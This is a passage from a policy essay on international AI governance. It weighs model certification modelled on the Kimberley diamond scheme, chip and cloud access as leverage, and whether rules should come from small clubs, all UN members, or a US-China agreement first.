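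Under a Kimberley-type scheme, a government would certify each model after independent tests, and participants would keep uncertified models out of their markets. The UN would endorse the scheme without making it binding. A certificate could contain a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if the file is altered. The hash would identify a model far better than a paper certificate identifies a diamond. But customers constantly adapt models by training them a little further, and each adapted version would have a new hash. Participants would have to certify thousands of versions or trust that small changes were harmless.

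Customs officers can't stop a download, so cloud companies and app stores would do most of the enforcement. Trade law would also be a problem. Access to a model over the internet is probably a service, and the WTO's agreement on services has exceptions for protecting life and for security. Participants might still want a waiver, as the diamond-trading countries did. In practice, the United States and China would both have to agree to it.

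The diamond ban worked on outsiders because members of the scheme accounted for nearly all the trade. An AI scheme that included only the United States or only China would leave customers with another large supplier. A country such as Zambia could then choose between two sets of certificates, and the groups issuing them would have reason to weaken their requirements to attract it.

### Chips and cloud access as leverage

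The supply of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated than international banking. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest features. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this concentration makes computing power unusually easy to govern. Large data centres are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell, and regulators can count chips.

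Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, resemble banks more closely. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that these companies identify their largest customers, as banks must. The idea suits training, because a large run needs more chips than a cloud company could overlook. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 90 days, a customer would have to rent about 32,000 chips.

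Running a stolen model may take only a single server with eight such chips. Customer checks could therefore catch a secret attempt to build a frontier model but would often miss a criminal using one. Better training methods also reduce the operations needed to reach a given ability, so a fixed threshold catches less each year.

Compared with access to banks, chips and cloud services differ as leverage in four main ways:

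- Speed: a bank can stop a payment today, and a cloud company can close an account almost as fast. Chips that a country already owns keep working for years.
- Reach: every economy needs foreign banks. A country with no plans for large data centres loses little if it can't buy the best chips, though losing cloud services would hurt its businesses.
- Who decides: thousands of banks react to FATF's lists separately. A few governments control chip exports, so a country that loses its supply knows whom to blame and with whom to bargain.
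- Substitutes: few currencies can replace the dollar, while Huawei and others sell Chinese AI chips. Each refusal gives buyers a reason to switch and Chinese firms more money to improve.

The United States also holds much of this leverage. It can use chips to press the Gulf states or Malaysia to adopt a rule, but hardly any country can press the United States the same way. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory, but both depend on American military protection.

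Chip controls could also do the same harm as de-risking. A cloud company that feared a fine might refuse all customers from countries with a poor rating, including universities and hospitals. Researchers in Africa already have very few advanced chips. Delangue warned the Council about an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few countries and everyone else, and careless controls would increase it.

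### Clubs, everyone, or two governments first

Keeping rules within a small group makes the most sense when they depend on secrets, such as detailed tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon. The Australia Group has handled similar information for decades, and non-members such as Singapore copy its lists. Western testing institutes could publish their general methods, keep the dangerous details secret, and let other countries adopt what they find useful. But China would remain outside the group and continue building frontier models.

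Universal negotiation has a better record than its critics acknowledge. States agreed on the 1999 convention against terrorist financing in little more than a year, in a committee open to all UN members. Some of the institutions needed for AI already exist. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, describes the 40-member scientific panel and the yearly dialogue that the General Assembly created. After the 2025 debate, the Stimson Center asked whether advanced countries would impose the rules or create them with everyone else. Officials in poorer countries have less reason to enforce imposed rules, and people there can be harmed by a model they had no part in building. The weakness of this route is that it depends on agreement among the great powers. Conditions for such agreement on terrorism were good in 1999, but the November vote suggests that they were poor for AI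 in 2026.

An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all the leading developers at once and remove the two most important vetoes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good precedent. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other countries then won changes, including an article that commits the parties to negotiate on disarmament. In June 1968 the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Even with the two strongest powers behind it, France and China did not join until 1992.

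This seems the most promising of the three routes for rules on developers, although the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is a very small start. As in 1968, other states should have a chance to amend any fuller agreement before being asked to adopt it.
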